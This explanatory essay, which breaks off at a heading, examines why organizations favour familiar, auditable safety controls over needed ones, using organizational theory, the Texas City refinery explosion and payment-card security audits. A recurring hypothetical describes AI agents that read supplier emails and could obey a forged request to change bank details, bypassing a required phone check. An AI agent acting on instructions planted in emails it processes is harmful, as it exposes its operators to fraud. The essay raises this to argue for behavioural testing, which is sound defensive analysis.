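# Why organizations adopt the safety controls they already know rather than the ones needed

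## What safety controls are and why familiar ones may come first

A safety control is any measure an organization takes to prevent, detect or limit harm. Examples include locked doors, pressure tests, second signatures on large payments and procedures for shutting down machines. Most organizations have many controls, most of which they adopted in response to earlier risks. When a new risk appears, managers decide which existing controls to extend to it and which new ones to build. Sociologists and management scholars have argued since the 1960s that this choice depends on much more than the risk itself.

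Suppose a company starts using AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to read suppliers' emails, check invoices and schedule payments. Its security staff give each agent an account with limited permissions, under the login rules that already cover employees. They also record everything the agents do in the company's existing log system. Both measures are sensible, but nobody at the company has tested how an agent behaves when its instructions conflict. A supplier's email might ask for new bank details to be entered at once, while the company's instructions require a phone call first. The agent has permission to edit bank details, so the login rules do not stop it. The log will record the change, but staff may not read the entry until after the money has been sent.

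The login rules and the logs are familiar controls because the organization, its staff or its industry used them for an earlier risk. The missing test may be a needed control. A control is needed if incident records, causal evidence or an analysis of the risk indicate that it would reduce the harm in question. A control can be both familiar and needed, as login rules are when the concern is that an agent will enter the payroll system without authorization.

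### Why "needed" is hard to establish in advance

Whether a control is needed depends on the harm it addresses, and there is little evidence about rare harms. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of how organizations learn from experience, calls this the paucity of experience problem. Disasters are few, each has many causes, and the disputes over blame and liability that follow make any lessons harder to identify.

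Years without an accident can be weak evidence that a plant's safety controls work. A plant with a 2 percent chance of a major accident each year has about an 82 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. A control that halved the yearly risk would raise that figure to about 90 percent. Ten quiet years are therefore almost as likely without the control as with it, and a manager who takes them as proof that existing controls work has learned very little. Levitt and March use the term superstitious learning for cases like this, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about how actions and outcomes are linked. An organization that keeps succeeding credits whatever routines it was following.

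Analysts can fill the gap by studying accidents that nearly happened, or by working out how one could happen. Imagined accidents provide more material and are less tied up with blame, but they introduce their own errors. After a disaster, people make the opposite mistake of overestimating how likely it was, so the control that would have stopped it can look more necessary than it was. A fair judgment of what an organization needed must be based on what its managers knew, or could have found out, at the time.

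### Familiarity

In the classic account, Richard Cyert and James March's 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, firms start looking for solutions when something goes wrong. They look first near the symptom and near what they already do, and they widen the search only if that fails. For example, a warehouse manager who notices rising theft might add a camera to the existing system before asking whether the night shift is badly organized.

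Familiar controls are also easier to remember. According to Levitt and March, people in organizations mostly match procedures to situations instead of calculating consequences, and they most easily recall the procedures they have used recently, often, and within their own department's usual channels. It therefore matters a great deal who receives a new problem. If the board makes the security department responsible for AI agents, the first proposals will probably concern accounts, permissions and logs, because the department handles those every day. The team that tests software before release might instead propose a test first.

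Practice then deepens the preference. An organization learns which procedure to use while also learning how to use it well. Levitt and March give the example of software. Staff come to prefer some systems over others while growing more skilled at the ones they use, so the results they see reflect both the quality of the system and their own skill. For example, an old inspection method might find 60 of every 100 faults when run by people who have mastered it, while a new method could find 90 but finds only 40 when run by beginners. A month's trial would favor the old method by 60 to 40. If the manager then keeps it, the staff get no further practice with the new one, and the next trial comes out the same way. This is a competency trap, in which good results with an inferior procedure keep an organization from gaining enough experience with a better one to benefit from it. March observed in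 *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) that improving skill at existing procedures makes experimenting with others less attractive.

An organization is unlikely to stay in this trap if the new method is so much better than the old one that even unskilled users see the difference. Being able to learn the new method quickly also helps. The theory therefore predicts the trap mainly where the better control is only moderately better, is slow to master, or has benefits that are hard to see, as controls against rare disasters often do.

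### Tools already bought

Legacy tooling means the software, contracts and procedures that an organization bought or built for earlier risks and now extends to a new one. It differs from familiarity, because a control can be familiar to everyone in an industry and still require a large purchase.

A rational manager would ignore money already spent, since it is gone whichever control they pick, but would consider what it bought. The log system's license covers one more data source, the staff know how to use the system, and the vendor offers an add-on under the existing contract. Our imaginary company can feed its agents' activity into that system in an afternoon. To test how the agents handle conflicting instructions, it would have to write realistic scenarios, build a copy of its payment system where mistakes don't move real money, and decide what counts as a pass.

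Research on manufacturing gives an idea of how large a head start experience can be. Studies of aircraft production in the 1930s and 1940s, which Levitt and March review, found that the labor cost of an airframe fell with the number already built, roughly as

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−a),

where C(n) is the labor cost of the nth airframe and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, each doubling of output cuts the cost by about a fifth, and the hundredth unit costs less than a quarter of the first. Nobody should assume that reviewing user accounts follows the same curve as riveting wings, and the rate varies widely even among factories. Still, if controls get cheaper with use at anything like this pace, a budget comparison between a practiced control and an untried one will favor the practiced one for reasons unrelated to how much harm either prevents.

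Existing tools also have defenders, because whoever is assigned a routine has a reason to argue for keeping it. The head of the log-monitoring team can point to a budget, a staff and a record of results, while a test that does not yet exist has no one in a similar position to argue for it. However, the evidence for legacy tooling as a separate cause is weaker than for familiarity, since the research on learning deals with routines in general and seldom separates the habit from the equipment. Job changes offer one way to tell the two apart. If a newly hired security chief buys a familiar tool for a firm that has never owned it, habit explains the choice better than past investment does.

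### Controls an outsider can check

Auditability is how easily an outsider can check, from records or measurements, that a control exists and works. Checking that a control exists can be much easier than checking that it works. An auditor can draw twenty names from a list of former employees and confirm within an hour that the company closed their accounts. To assess a test of an AI agent's behavior, the same auditor would need to judge whether the scenarios were hard enough, whether they resembled real work, and whether the agent would act the same way outside the test. A certificate that the test took place is easy to produce but doesn't establish any of these things.

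Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued that organizations change when they try to make themselves checkable. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and holds that audits often have unintended and harmful effects on the organizations that undergo them, because audits bring their own values with them. According to the London School of Economics, Power found that organizations were adopting quantitative performance measures in order to become auditable. This finding bears on the choice of controls because the prospect of an audit shaped the organizations' work before any auditor examined it.

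The anthropologists Shore and Wright (2026), for example, recall in *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* how schools, universities and charities across the United Kingdom prepared for inspection by producing paper trails, records and minutes. They say that attention to efficiency savings and productivity, which were measured, drew staff away from teaching, research and the care of students. This is testimony from two people who disliked the change, and they don't estimate how much teaching suffered. But the mechanism is plausible, and economists have modeled it as a choice between measured and unmeasured effort.

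Organizations can choose a control because it is easy to audit, even if it is unfamiliar and expensive. If a large customer demands a third-party audit, meaning an assessment by a body independent of the organization, managers may build an entirely new system of records. The sign of this motive is that they introduce the control when an audit is due, regardless of the level of risk.

### Imitation and the look of responsibility

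An organization's managers watch other organizations, and they answer to regulators, insurers, courts and customers who have their own expectations. The discussion so far has mostly left out these influences.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organization's formal structure, meaning its departments, job titles, policies and written procedures, from what its people do all day. They argued that many elements of formal structure spread because society has come to regard them as proper, whatever their effect on the work. In one of their examples, organizations need safety rules, safety departments and No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, and they need the signs "regardless of their enforcement". It follows that an organization that builds an unusual control has no accepted way to justify it if things go wrong. A manager who followed the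 industry's standard procedure before an accident can call the decision prudent, while one who spent the same money on an unfamiliar test has more explaining to do, even if the test was the better choice.

When the structure exists for appearance, close inspection is a threat because it would reveal the gap between the written procedure and the daily work. Organizations respond by letting the two drift apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, and by turning evaluation into a ceremony. Outsiders often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value. This tendency should be strongest where results are hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car and reject it, but discrediting a high school diploma by examining its holder is much harder. Protection against a rare accident is more like the diploma, since most of the time there is no result to examine.

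In a 1983 article, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell examined why organizations in the same field end up with the same structures. They distinguished three pressures: coercive pressure from governments and others with power over the organization; mimetic pressure, the tendency to copy others when the right course is uncertain; and normative pressure from professions whose members train alike and move between employers. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of the cases behind the idea. The New York public television station WNET faced severe budget cuts and critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to look like any other broadcaster. A company facing AI risk for the first time is under similar pressures because it is unsure what to do, regulators are nervous,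 and its consultants have recently advised its competitors.

For new technologies, though, the studies that Levitt and March review suggest that the fit between the technology and the organization matters more than imitation. In research on American cities' adoption of civil service reform and on air forces' purchases of advanced weapons, fit better explained early adoption, while imitation better explained late adoption. Similarly, the first firms to apply a familiar control to a new risk may have had good reasons that later firms never examined.

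Imitation does the most damage when the people who are supposed to check a control also take its appearance as proof that it works. The sociologist Lauren Edelman documented this in American employment law. Congress banned employment discrimination in 1964 but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies, often without giving them the authority to change anything. This is symbolic compliance, which means adopting the visible form of a requirement without the change in practice it was meant to bring. Lawyers told clients that these structures offered protection, then made the same argument in court, and judges came to agree. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article on Edelman's book *Working Law*, describes the result as practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but change little.

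*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly treated the mere presence of structures such as grievance procedures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. They did this most when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal theory required a ruling on something unobservable, such as the employer's intent. Using the same data, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on the structures without examining whether they were adequate. This association was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor plaintiffs. Some of it could run the other way, since a judge already persuaded by the employer's case may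 cite its grievance procedure as a further reason. Even so, the rise in deference over three decades is hard to explain by employers' cases getting better every year.

The same literature contains an exception. Krieger and colleagues cite 2006 research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, which found that compliance agreements with hiring or promotion targets and deadlines increased the number of women and minority managers when employers were held accountable for meeting them. Diversity training and networking programs did little to increase those numbers. Both kinds of measure are formal and can be audited on paper, but the agreements also tied the employer to a result.

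### The case for starting with what is familiar

A firm that begins with a familiar control may still have taken the right first step. Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do whatever the cause, including causes that nobody has thought to test for. A company that discovered through testing that its agent obeys forged emails, but had never restricted the agent's access, would still be exposed to the danger. Changing too often can also keep an organization from learning, Levitt and March warn, because it never sees enough of any one arrangement. They add that practice is an advantage when the practiced procedure is also the best available.

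Cost can also justify adopting the familiar control first. Suppose the imaginary company expects to lose $1 million a year to agents' errors. Extending the logs costs $10,000 and prevents a tenth of the loss, while testing for conflicts costs $200,000 and prevents half of whatever loss remains. The logs prevent far more loss per dollar, so a sensible manager buys them first. That leaves $900,000 of expected loss, and the test would prevent $450,000 of it for $200,000, so the manager should then buy the test too. In this example, the low cost of the logs explains why they come first, but it wouldn't explain a decision to skip the test.

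Sometimes the familiar control is the only one ready to use. For a new hazard there may be no test that specialists trust, and a premature test produces a score that nobody can interpret or, worse, one that gives false reassurance. I find this the most persuasive defense of familiar controls in the early years of a technology, but the least persuasive as time passes, because methods mature through use. If every firm waits for a mature test before trying one, the whole industry stays in the competency trap, and the familiar control remains the only mature option because nobody uses the alternatives.

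Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether ceremonial structures do harm overall. They wrote that such structures can shield poor work from scrutiny but can also commit people to acting in good faith, which may serve an organization better in the long run. For example, a safety department created for show may hire someone who takes the job seriously.

### Four questions for each case

Deciding between these explanations requires evidence from particular cases. Most of what matters in each case is which controls came first, why the organization chose them, whether they reduced the harm, and whether they displaced or supported other controls.

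The order in which controls were adopted is the easiest of these to establish but the least informative, since all the accounts above, sympathetic or critical, allow familiar controls to come first. Motives are harder to establish. Budgets, minutes and the timing of a decision can show whether managers compared the options against the risk or chose what was already available, but organizations record their reasons selectively and with their readers in mind. Any reduction in harm has to be measured directly, for instance by counting fraudulent payments rather than accounts reviewed.

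The fourth question depends on the distinction in economics between substitutes and complements. Two controls are substitutes if more effort on one makes work on the other harder, and complements if it makes that work easier. Logs and behavioral tests could be either. An engineer who spends the week clearing log alerts has no time to write test scenarios, but the logs might contain real examples of conflicting instructions, which would make good scenarios much quicker to write. Familiar controls do the most harm as substitutes, when they use up the money and attention that a needed control requires, or when they lead a board or a judge to believe that nothing more needs to be done.

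The claim that organizations favor familiar controls at the expense of needed ones would be weaker if firms adopted unfamiliar controls promptly once good evidence for them appeared, if familiar controls cut the harm substantially, or if organizations that began with familiar controls moved on to the needed ones sooner than those that did not. Well-documented cases are a biased sample for testing this, because investigators write long reports about refineries that explode and seldom about refineries where an old procedure worked. Failures can show how the mechanism operates, but measuring how common it is requires surveys, experiments and comparisons that include organizations where nothing went wrong.

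## The Texas City refinery: counting injuries while explosion risk grew

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reviewed over 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews for its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). At the CSB's urging, BP also commissioned an outside panel led by former secretary of state James Baker to examine all five of its American refineries. Both the CSB and the Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) concluded that BP had relied on low injury rates as a sign of safety while leaving the risk of a major accident largely unmanaged.

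The accident began when operators restarted a unit that makes gasoline components after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom and showed the level falling while the tower filled. A separate high-level alarm failed. When the tower overflowed, relief valves sent the liquid to a 1950s drum with a stack open to the air, and the liquid shot out of the top. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

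Several controls could have prevented or reduced the deaths. An automatic shutoff would have kept the tower from overfilling. A flare, which burns escaping vapor under controlled conditions, would have made the release far less dangerous. In 2002, BP engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

### Personal safety and process safety

Engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls, vehicle accidents and similar events that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including people outside the plant. Process safety depends mostly on the design and upkeep of equipment, on alarms, and on how well operators are trained for abnormal conditions, and gloves and harnesses do little to improve it.

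Personal injuries are common enough to compare from year to year. If a refinery with 1,800 workers recorded 18 injuries a year, and new rules for ladders and gloves cut that to nine, managers would have fair evidence of an improvement within a year or two. Explosions are too rare for such a comparison. According to the Baker Panel, even the accidents that do happen are a poor guide, because their causes are often unrelated.

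Managers can count warning signs instead. Lagging indicators measure failures that have already happened, such as leaks, while leading indicators measure whether precautions are in place, such as the share of inspections done on time. Texas City had plenty of warning signs of both kinds. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. The refinery's computers stored these readings, but operators did not report the deviations and managers did not look them up. The same stack had also released flammable material in eight earlier incidents. Staff recorded five as environmental releases and did not enter the other three in any database. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

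### What BP measured and rewarded

The refinery's bonus plan gave cost-cutting categories a weight of 50 percent and safety 10 percent. For 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in the plan was the recordable injury rate, which is the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year. Managers' individual contracts also covered deaths, days away from work and vehicle accidents, but not process safety.

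By these measures the refinery was doing well, with an injury rate a third of the industry average. In July 2004 local managers told a visiting BP executive that the rate was the "best ever". On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance might also be the best ever. Three workers had died there in 2004, but BP's formula counted a death the same as any other recordable injury, so the deaths barely moved the rate. The rate may also have understated injuries, since the refinery's business plan for 2005 warned that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

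Process safety was getting worse over the same period. The refinery reported 399 unplanned escapes of material from its pipes and vessels in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. More diligent reporting could explain part of the rise, but equipment was also out of service more often, and a ruptured furnace pipe caused a $30 million fire in March 2004. BP's senior refining executives considered stepping in. According to the CSB, a BP vice president said they held back because injury rates had improved.

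People who had the power to intervene therefore saw good injury figures and concluded that they did not need to act. This harm had little to do with how many hours staff spent on preventing falls.

### Why injuries came first

Injury rates were familiar and easy to audit. American law required employers to record injuries but did not require an equivalent count for process safety, so the Baker Panel found the industry's reliance on injury rates unsurprising. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, also relied on them to choose sites for inspection. After an explosion killed 23 people at another Texas plant in 1989, OSHA said it would stop using injury rates alone for this purpose. But from 1995 to March 2005, it carried out no planned comprehensive process-safety inspection at any oil refinery.

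BP also compared itself with competitors, a form of the imitation that sociologists describe. Its benchmarking service covered costs, staffing and energy use, but had no specific measure of process safety. The comparison indicated that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries. Managers set a goal of closing the 25 percent gap, although internal studies had already blamed the plant's poor condition on years of maintenance cuts.

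Controls on workers' behavior cost less than new equipment. The refinery had run programs since 1997 in which staff watched one another work and commented on unsafe acts, and in 2004 they logged 48,000 such observations. A strategy document from that July stated that the refinery would rely on "people-dependent and operational controls" where it could, to save capital, and that this left less margin for human error. Managers also changed jobs quickly. Consultants who surveyed the workforce just before the explosion noted that injuries counted against whoever was in charge at the time, while the results of neglected equipment might appear under a later manager.

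Ignorance is a less convincing explanation, because BP's managers could have known before 2005 that they needed to track process safety directly. Three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000 led British regulators and BP's own engineers to conclude that injury figures were a poor guide to major hazards. In 2004 three BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article making this point.

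The comparison with AI is weak here because refinery engineers understood what happens when a tower overflows and how a flare limits the damage. Specialists still disagree about which tests and safeguards would prevent the worst harms from advanced AI systems, so an AI company that neglects one may be making a reasonable guess under uncertainty. BP mostly lacked that excuse, although advice was not unanimous. In 1992, OSHA cited a similar drum as unsafe but withdrew the citation after Amoco, which owned the refinery at the time, argued that the design met industry standards.

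### A model of audited and unaudited effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. For example, critics of a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In another example, closer to a refinery, a worker paid for each item produced may take poor care of the machines.

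A simplified version leaves out their treatment of risk and measurement error. A manager puts effort *a* into an audited control and effort *u* into an unaudited one. Each unit of audited effort earns a reward A, such as a bonus. Each unit of unaudited effort earns U, which might be professional pride or relief from the fear of an explosion. The effort costs the manager

(a² + u²)/2 + k·a·u.

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. They are substitutes if k is positive and complements if it is negative.

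The manager keeps adding effort to each control until the next unit costs as much as it earns:

A = a + k·u and U = u + k·a.

Replacing u in the first equation with U − k·a, and then doing the same for a in the second, gives

a = (A − kU)/(1 − k²) and u = (U − kA)/(1 − k²).

Suppose U is 0.6 and each unit of unaudited effort protects four times as much as a unit of audited effort. The table shows what happens when the company raises the audited reward from 0.6 to 1.0. The numbers are invented for illustration.

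| k | Reward A | Audited effort a | Unaudited effort u | Total protection (a + 4u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.47 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 6.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7.60 |

When the two kinds of effort are substitutes, increasing the reward more than doubles the audited score but reduces total protection by about a quarter. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the plant had become much safer. The same increase raises both kinds of effort when they are complements.

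Rewarding the audited control draws effort away from the unaudited one when k is positive. If the unaudited control protects w times as much per unit, raising A reduces total protection only when k is greater than 1/w. In the example, that threshold is 0.25, so with k at 0.2 the manager would do less unaudited work but the plant would still become slightly safer. Familiar controls are most harmful when they compete strongly with a control that protects much more.

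False reassurance lowers U in the model. If a good injury rate convinces managers that an explosion is unlikely, they see less reason to work on preventing one. When k is 0.5 and A is 1.0, lowering U from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces unaudited effort to zero and total protection to 1.0. Reassurance reduces unaudited effort even when k is zero, meaning the two controls do not compete.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that when tasks compete for a worker's attention, an employer may do best to weaken the reward for the measured task, sometimes to nothing, even if the measurement is perfectly accurate. The employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. They cited research finding that electronics firms tended to use salaried sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. That evidence concerns pay and contracts, so applying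 the model to safety requires a further inference.

### Did the two kinds of safety compete?

A change to the bonus formula at Texas City resembles an experiment. The refinery tracked the share of process-safety tasks, such as repairs recommended after an audit, that staff completed on time. In 2003 managers removed this figure from the formula. The completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the process safety manager linked the fall to the change in bonuses. Budgets and leadership were also changing, so the bonus change may not explain the whole decline. In the model, removing the figure lowers U, which reduces u whatever the sign of k. The episode is therefore good evidence that staff responded to rewards, but it cannot show that injury prevention crowded out process safety.

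Some evidence suggests that other programs crowded out work on process safety. The Baker Panel found that head office had overloaded refinery staff with programs, and that this might have undermined process safety. In 2004 Texas City expanded the budget for its behavior program and gave nearly all employees new training in it. Meanwhile, its central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulator for practicing dangerous startups.

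Cost-cutting probably did more damage than either program, and it is an alternative explanation for much of the neglect. BP set targets of 25 percent budget cuts in both 1999 and 2005. The CSB concluded that these cuts impaired process safety. The Baker Panel could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects for budgetary reasons, but it found that resources were not always adequate. Cost-cutting was worth five times as much as safety in the bonus plan, so even a manager who ignored injuries would have had a strong reason to put off repairs.

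Other evidence suggests that personal and process safety can be complements. The consultants at Texas City thought that living with dangerous equipment made workers more willing to take risks. If they were right, repairing the equipment would also have encouraged safer behavior. The 48,000 observations could also have helped process safety if observers had noted leaking flanges and broken gauges along with missing gloves, but the program did not usually cover equipment or management. So whether k was positive depended partly on how BP designed the work.

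Personal safety and process safety can be hard to separate. In September 2004, hot water and steam burned three Texas City workers, killing two, when they opened a pipe they believed was isolated. The CSB classed the accident as a process safety failure, although it could look like a personal safety failure because it hurt only the people doing the job. The workers had followed the established procedure, and the piping had no valve that would have let them check for pressure. A company that sorted accidents by the number of people hurt could easily have responded by reminding workers again to follow the rules.

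The mistake at Texas City was to use the injury rate as a measure of all safety. Counting injuries still makes sense, because falls kill people even at plants that never explode. A contractor died in a fall at Texas City in May 2004.

### Counting leaks and fires

In 2007 the CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), which is the industry's trade association, and the main refinery workers' union develop a standard set of process safety indicators. API issued the standard, RP 754, in April 2010, and API (2026) announced a fourth edition in August 2026. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious releases, fires and explosions, and Tier 2 covers lesser ones. Companies can publish both, but Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use because the useful warning signs differ between plants.

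This approach addresses the multitask problem in another way, by making the neglected control easier to audit instead of weakening the reward for the audited one. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) accepted the standard as an adequate alternative to what the agency had requested. The agency had wanted the drafting committee to include regulators, environmental groups and community leaders. API had sought broad participation, but none of these groups took part.

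Refineries have reported fewer serious events since then. According to API, the five-year average rate of Tier 1 events fell by 33 percent between 2012 and 2025, and the Tier 2 average by 34 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the 2012 averages cover only two years, including 2011, which was unusually bad. Measured from 2015, the first year with five full years of data, the declines are about 26 and 28 percent. Most of the improvement came before 2020, and the averages have been roughly flat since.

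It is hard to say how much of the decline is due to the indicators, because the data begin after the standard came out and there is no comparison group of refineries that did not use it. Companies also report their own events, and a published count gives them a reason to classify a borderline leak as minor. Still, the decline is some evidence that the industry did more than fill out forms, since Tier 1 and Tier 2 events are actual fires and releases, which paperwork alone would not reduce.

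Serious accidents have continued. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) links the Texas City explosion to a later fatal release and fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. The Baker Panel had earlier found that the Toledo refinery reported 99 leaks in 2005, more than five times as many as any other BP refinery outside Texas. In oil and gas production, the fatal accident rate has fallen by more than 90 percent since 1985, according to JPT's *Report Presents Complex Safety Picture as Fatalities Rise but Fatality Rate Dips*. Explosions, fires and burns still accounted for 41 percent of that industry's 32 deaths in 2024, although one large accident can greatly change that share.

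The new indicators have not solved the problem of counting rare events. The 92 refineries in API's survey for 2025 reported 77 Tier 1 events, fewer than one each on average, and API warns that year-to-year changes are unreliable. A single refinery can learn little from its own Tier 1 count, so it has to watch the earlier warning signs in Tiers 3 and 4. API does not collect those figures, so outsiders cannot use its survey to check whether a refinery is acting on those warnings.

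## Payment-card audits and an experiment with independent auditors

Refineries count their own leaks and fires, and outsiders can do little to check the figures. Companies that take card payments have to satisfy an outside examiner every few months, which should make their security easier to judge. But the company usually chooses and pays the examiner, who may lose a customer by being strict. One group of researchers tested examiners by hiring them to inspect a deliberately insecure online shop. Another group, working with a pollution regulator in India, stopped companies there from choosing their own examiners.

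### Who sets the standard and who pays for the check

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council. It maintains the Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to every organization that stores, processes or transmits card data. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes version 3.2.1, which had 12 requirements divided into 79 items, ranging from network security and access control to testing and staff management. Most were familiar controls. Large companies already ran firewalls, issued passwords and installed software updates before the card companies wrote these practices into a common standard and made them compulsory for small shops too.

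The standard is binding mainly through contracts. Card companies require banks to comply, and a bank that handles a shop's card payments requires the shop to comply. A shop that can't show it complies may lose its account. American federal law does not require compliance, although a few states' laws refer to the standard. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for answering the compliance forms untruthfully, but a card company may fine a merchant if a breach follows.

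Every merchant fills in a self-assessment questionnaire and each quarter hires an approved scanning vendor, a company that probes its website for weaknesses from the outside. Only merchants with more than about six million card transactions a year always need an on-site audit, in which a qualified security assessor interviews staff and examines settings. For merchants with between one and six million, whether they need one depends on the card company or bank. Most online shops are far smaller, so they do not get an on-site audit.

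The bank therefore depends heavily on the questionnaire. The fullest version for merchants had 340 questions, of which 271 concerned company policies and features of the shop's software that no outside scan can check. A scanner could check 31 of the other 69, which concerned technical security. The bank thus relied on the merchant's word for about nine-tenths of the 340 answers.

The merchant picks its scanning vendor from the Council's list and pays it. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient vendor might earn more, because customers who keep failing can switch to another vendor. The Council tries to counter this by testing vendors on a mock website before it approves them. It also told the researchers that it warns or removes vendors based on customer feedback. Such feedback may catch scanners that raise false alarms, but a merchant has little reason to complain about passing too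 easily.

### Target, certified two months before the theft

In November and December 2013, thieves broke into the network of Target, one of the largest American retailers. They stole about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*, which put the company's reported costs at $248 million. Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told a Senate committee that an audit had found its systems compliant with PCI DSS that September. The trade publication Digital Transactions noted that several other retailers and payment processors had also passed an annual inspection less than a year before reporting a breach.

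The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs how the thieves got in and moved the data to a server in Eastern Europe. According to excerpts published by the technology site Bizety, they first got in through a small heating and air-conditioning contractor in Pennsylvania that had weak security but had access to Target's network. IBTimes UK reports that the committee's staff found no sign that Target had responded to automated warnings that someone was installing malicious software. Other warnings had shown the route the attackers would use to take the data out.

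Mulligan gave no details of the September audit, so outsiders cannot know exactly what the assessor examined. PCI DSS covered network security and access to card data, and Rahaman and colleagues attribute the theft to insecure practices inside Target's network. The assessor may therefore have missed weaknesses that already existed. But an audit of Target's card systems would not normally extend to a heating contractor's computers, and a certificate issued in September could not show how staff would handle an alarm in November.

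The law firm Wiggin and Dana described Target as having a sophisticated security staff and substantial systems as well as the certificate. Its detection system worked, but its response failed. The imaginary company that records everything its AI agents do but may not read the entries in time has the same weakness.

Cases like this don't show that certification is useless, because if nearly every large retailer is certified, nearly every one that suffers a breach will be certified too. Researchers can judge the certificate only by comparing certified companies with similar uncertified ones or by testing the inspections directly. Rahaman and colleagues took the second approach.

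### A shop built to fail

The researchers added 35 security flaws to a popular software package for online shops. An outside scanner could in principle detect 29 of these, and the Council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of the 29 before a vendor could certify the shop. The researchers bought or borrowed six commercial scanning services, four of them approved by the Council. After each scan, they fixed only what the service told them to fix and ordered another, until the service certified the shop with any remaining flaws still in place.

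| Price per year | Approved by the Council | Flaws found, of 29 | Found, but no fix required | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,995 and $495 (two services, one system) | Yes | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| $804 | No | 7 | 4 | 25 |
| $250 | Yes | 16 | 3 | 15 |
| $236 | No | 16 | 7 | 20 |

Fixing one flaw sometimes removed another, so the columns do not add up exactly. All six services certified a shop with serious weaknesses. None noticed that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption. Price was a poor guide to quality, since one of the two services in the first row cost six times as much as the other but used the same scanning system.

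Two problems produced these results. In some cases the service found a flaw and let it pass. All six services saw that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the Council's guidelines treat as grounds for automatic failure, but only two required a fix. A wish to keep customers would explain this, but the researchers did not observe the vendors' motives, and some vendors may simply have disagreed about how serious the flaw was.

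In other cases the scanners looked for flaws but missed them. SQL injection is an attack in which someone types database commands into a form, such as a login page, and the website carries them out. The test shop had two SQL injection flaws, and none of the six services found either. They had looked, each sending between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, according to the shop's records. Of four general-purpose website scanners, only one found either flaw, and it missed the other. A completely honest vendor with the same tools would also have missed these flaws.

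The researchers next examined 1,203 real websites that accepted cards, using 17 tests that would not disrupt a working shop. They found at least one flaw on 94 percent of the sites and at least one that should have prevented certification on 86 percent. They assumed that the shops held certificates, because banks require them, but did not confirm this for each shop. The most common serious flaw, on 63 percent of the sites, was a failure to check that program code loaded from other companies had not been altered. Attackers can exploit this to steal card numbers, but they first have to tamper with the other company's code.

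The same data contain some evidence that scanning works. Three flaws never survived certification by any of the six services: a default database password, file directories open to browsing, and an outdated web command that helps attackers. The researchers found the first two on none of the 1,203 sites and the third on 4 percent. By contrast, 63 percent of sites had unchecked outside code, which only one service had insisted on fixing. So merchants may well have fixed the flaws that their scanners reliably made them fix. But hosting companies may instead have switched these features off for everyone, and the gentle tests could have missed some open directories. One exception to the pattern is an old encryption protocol that 62 percent of sites still supported, although four of the six services had made the researchers remove it.

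### What perfect compliance leaves out

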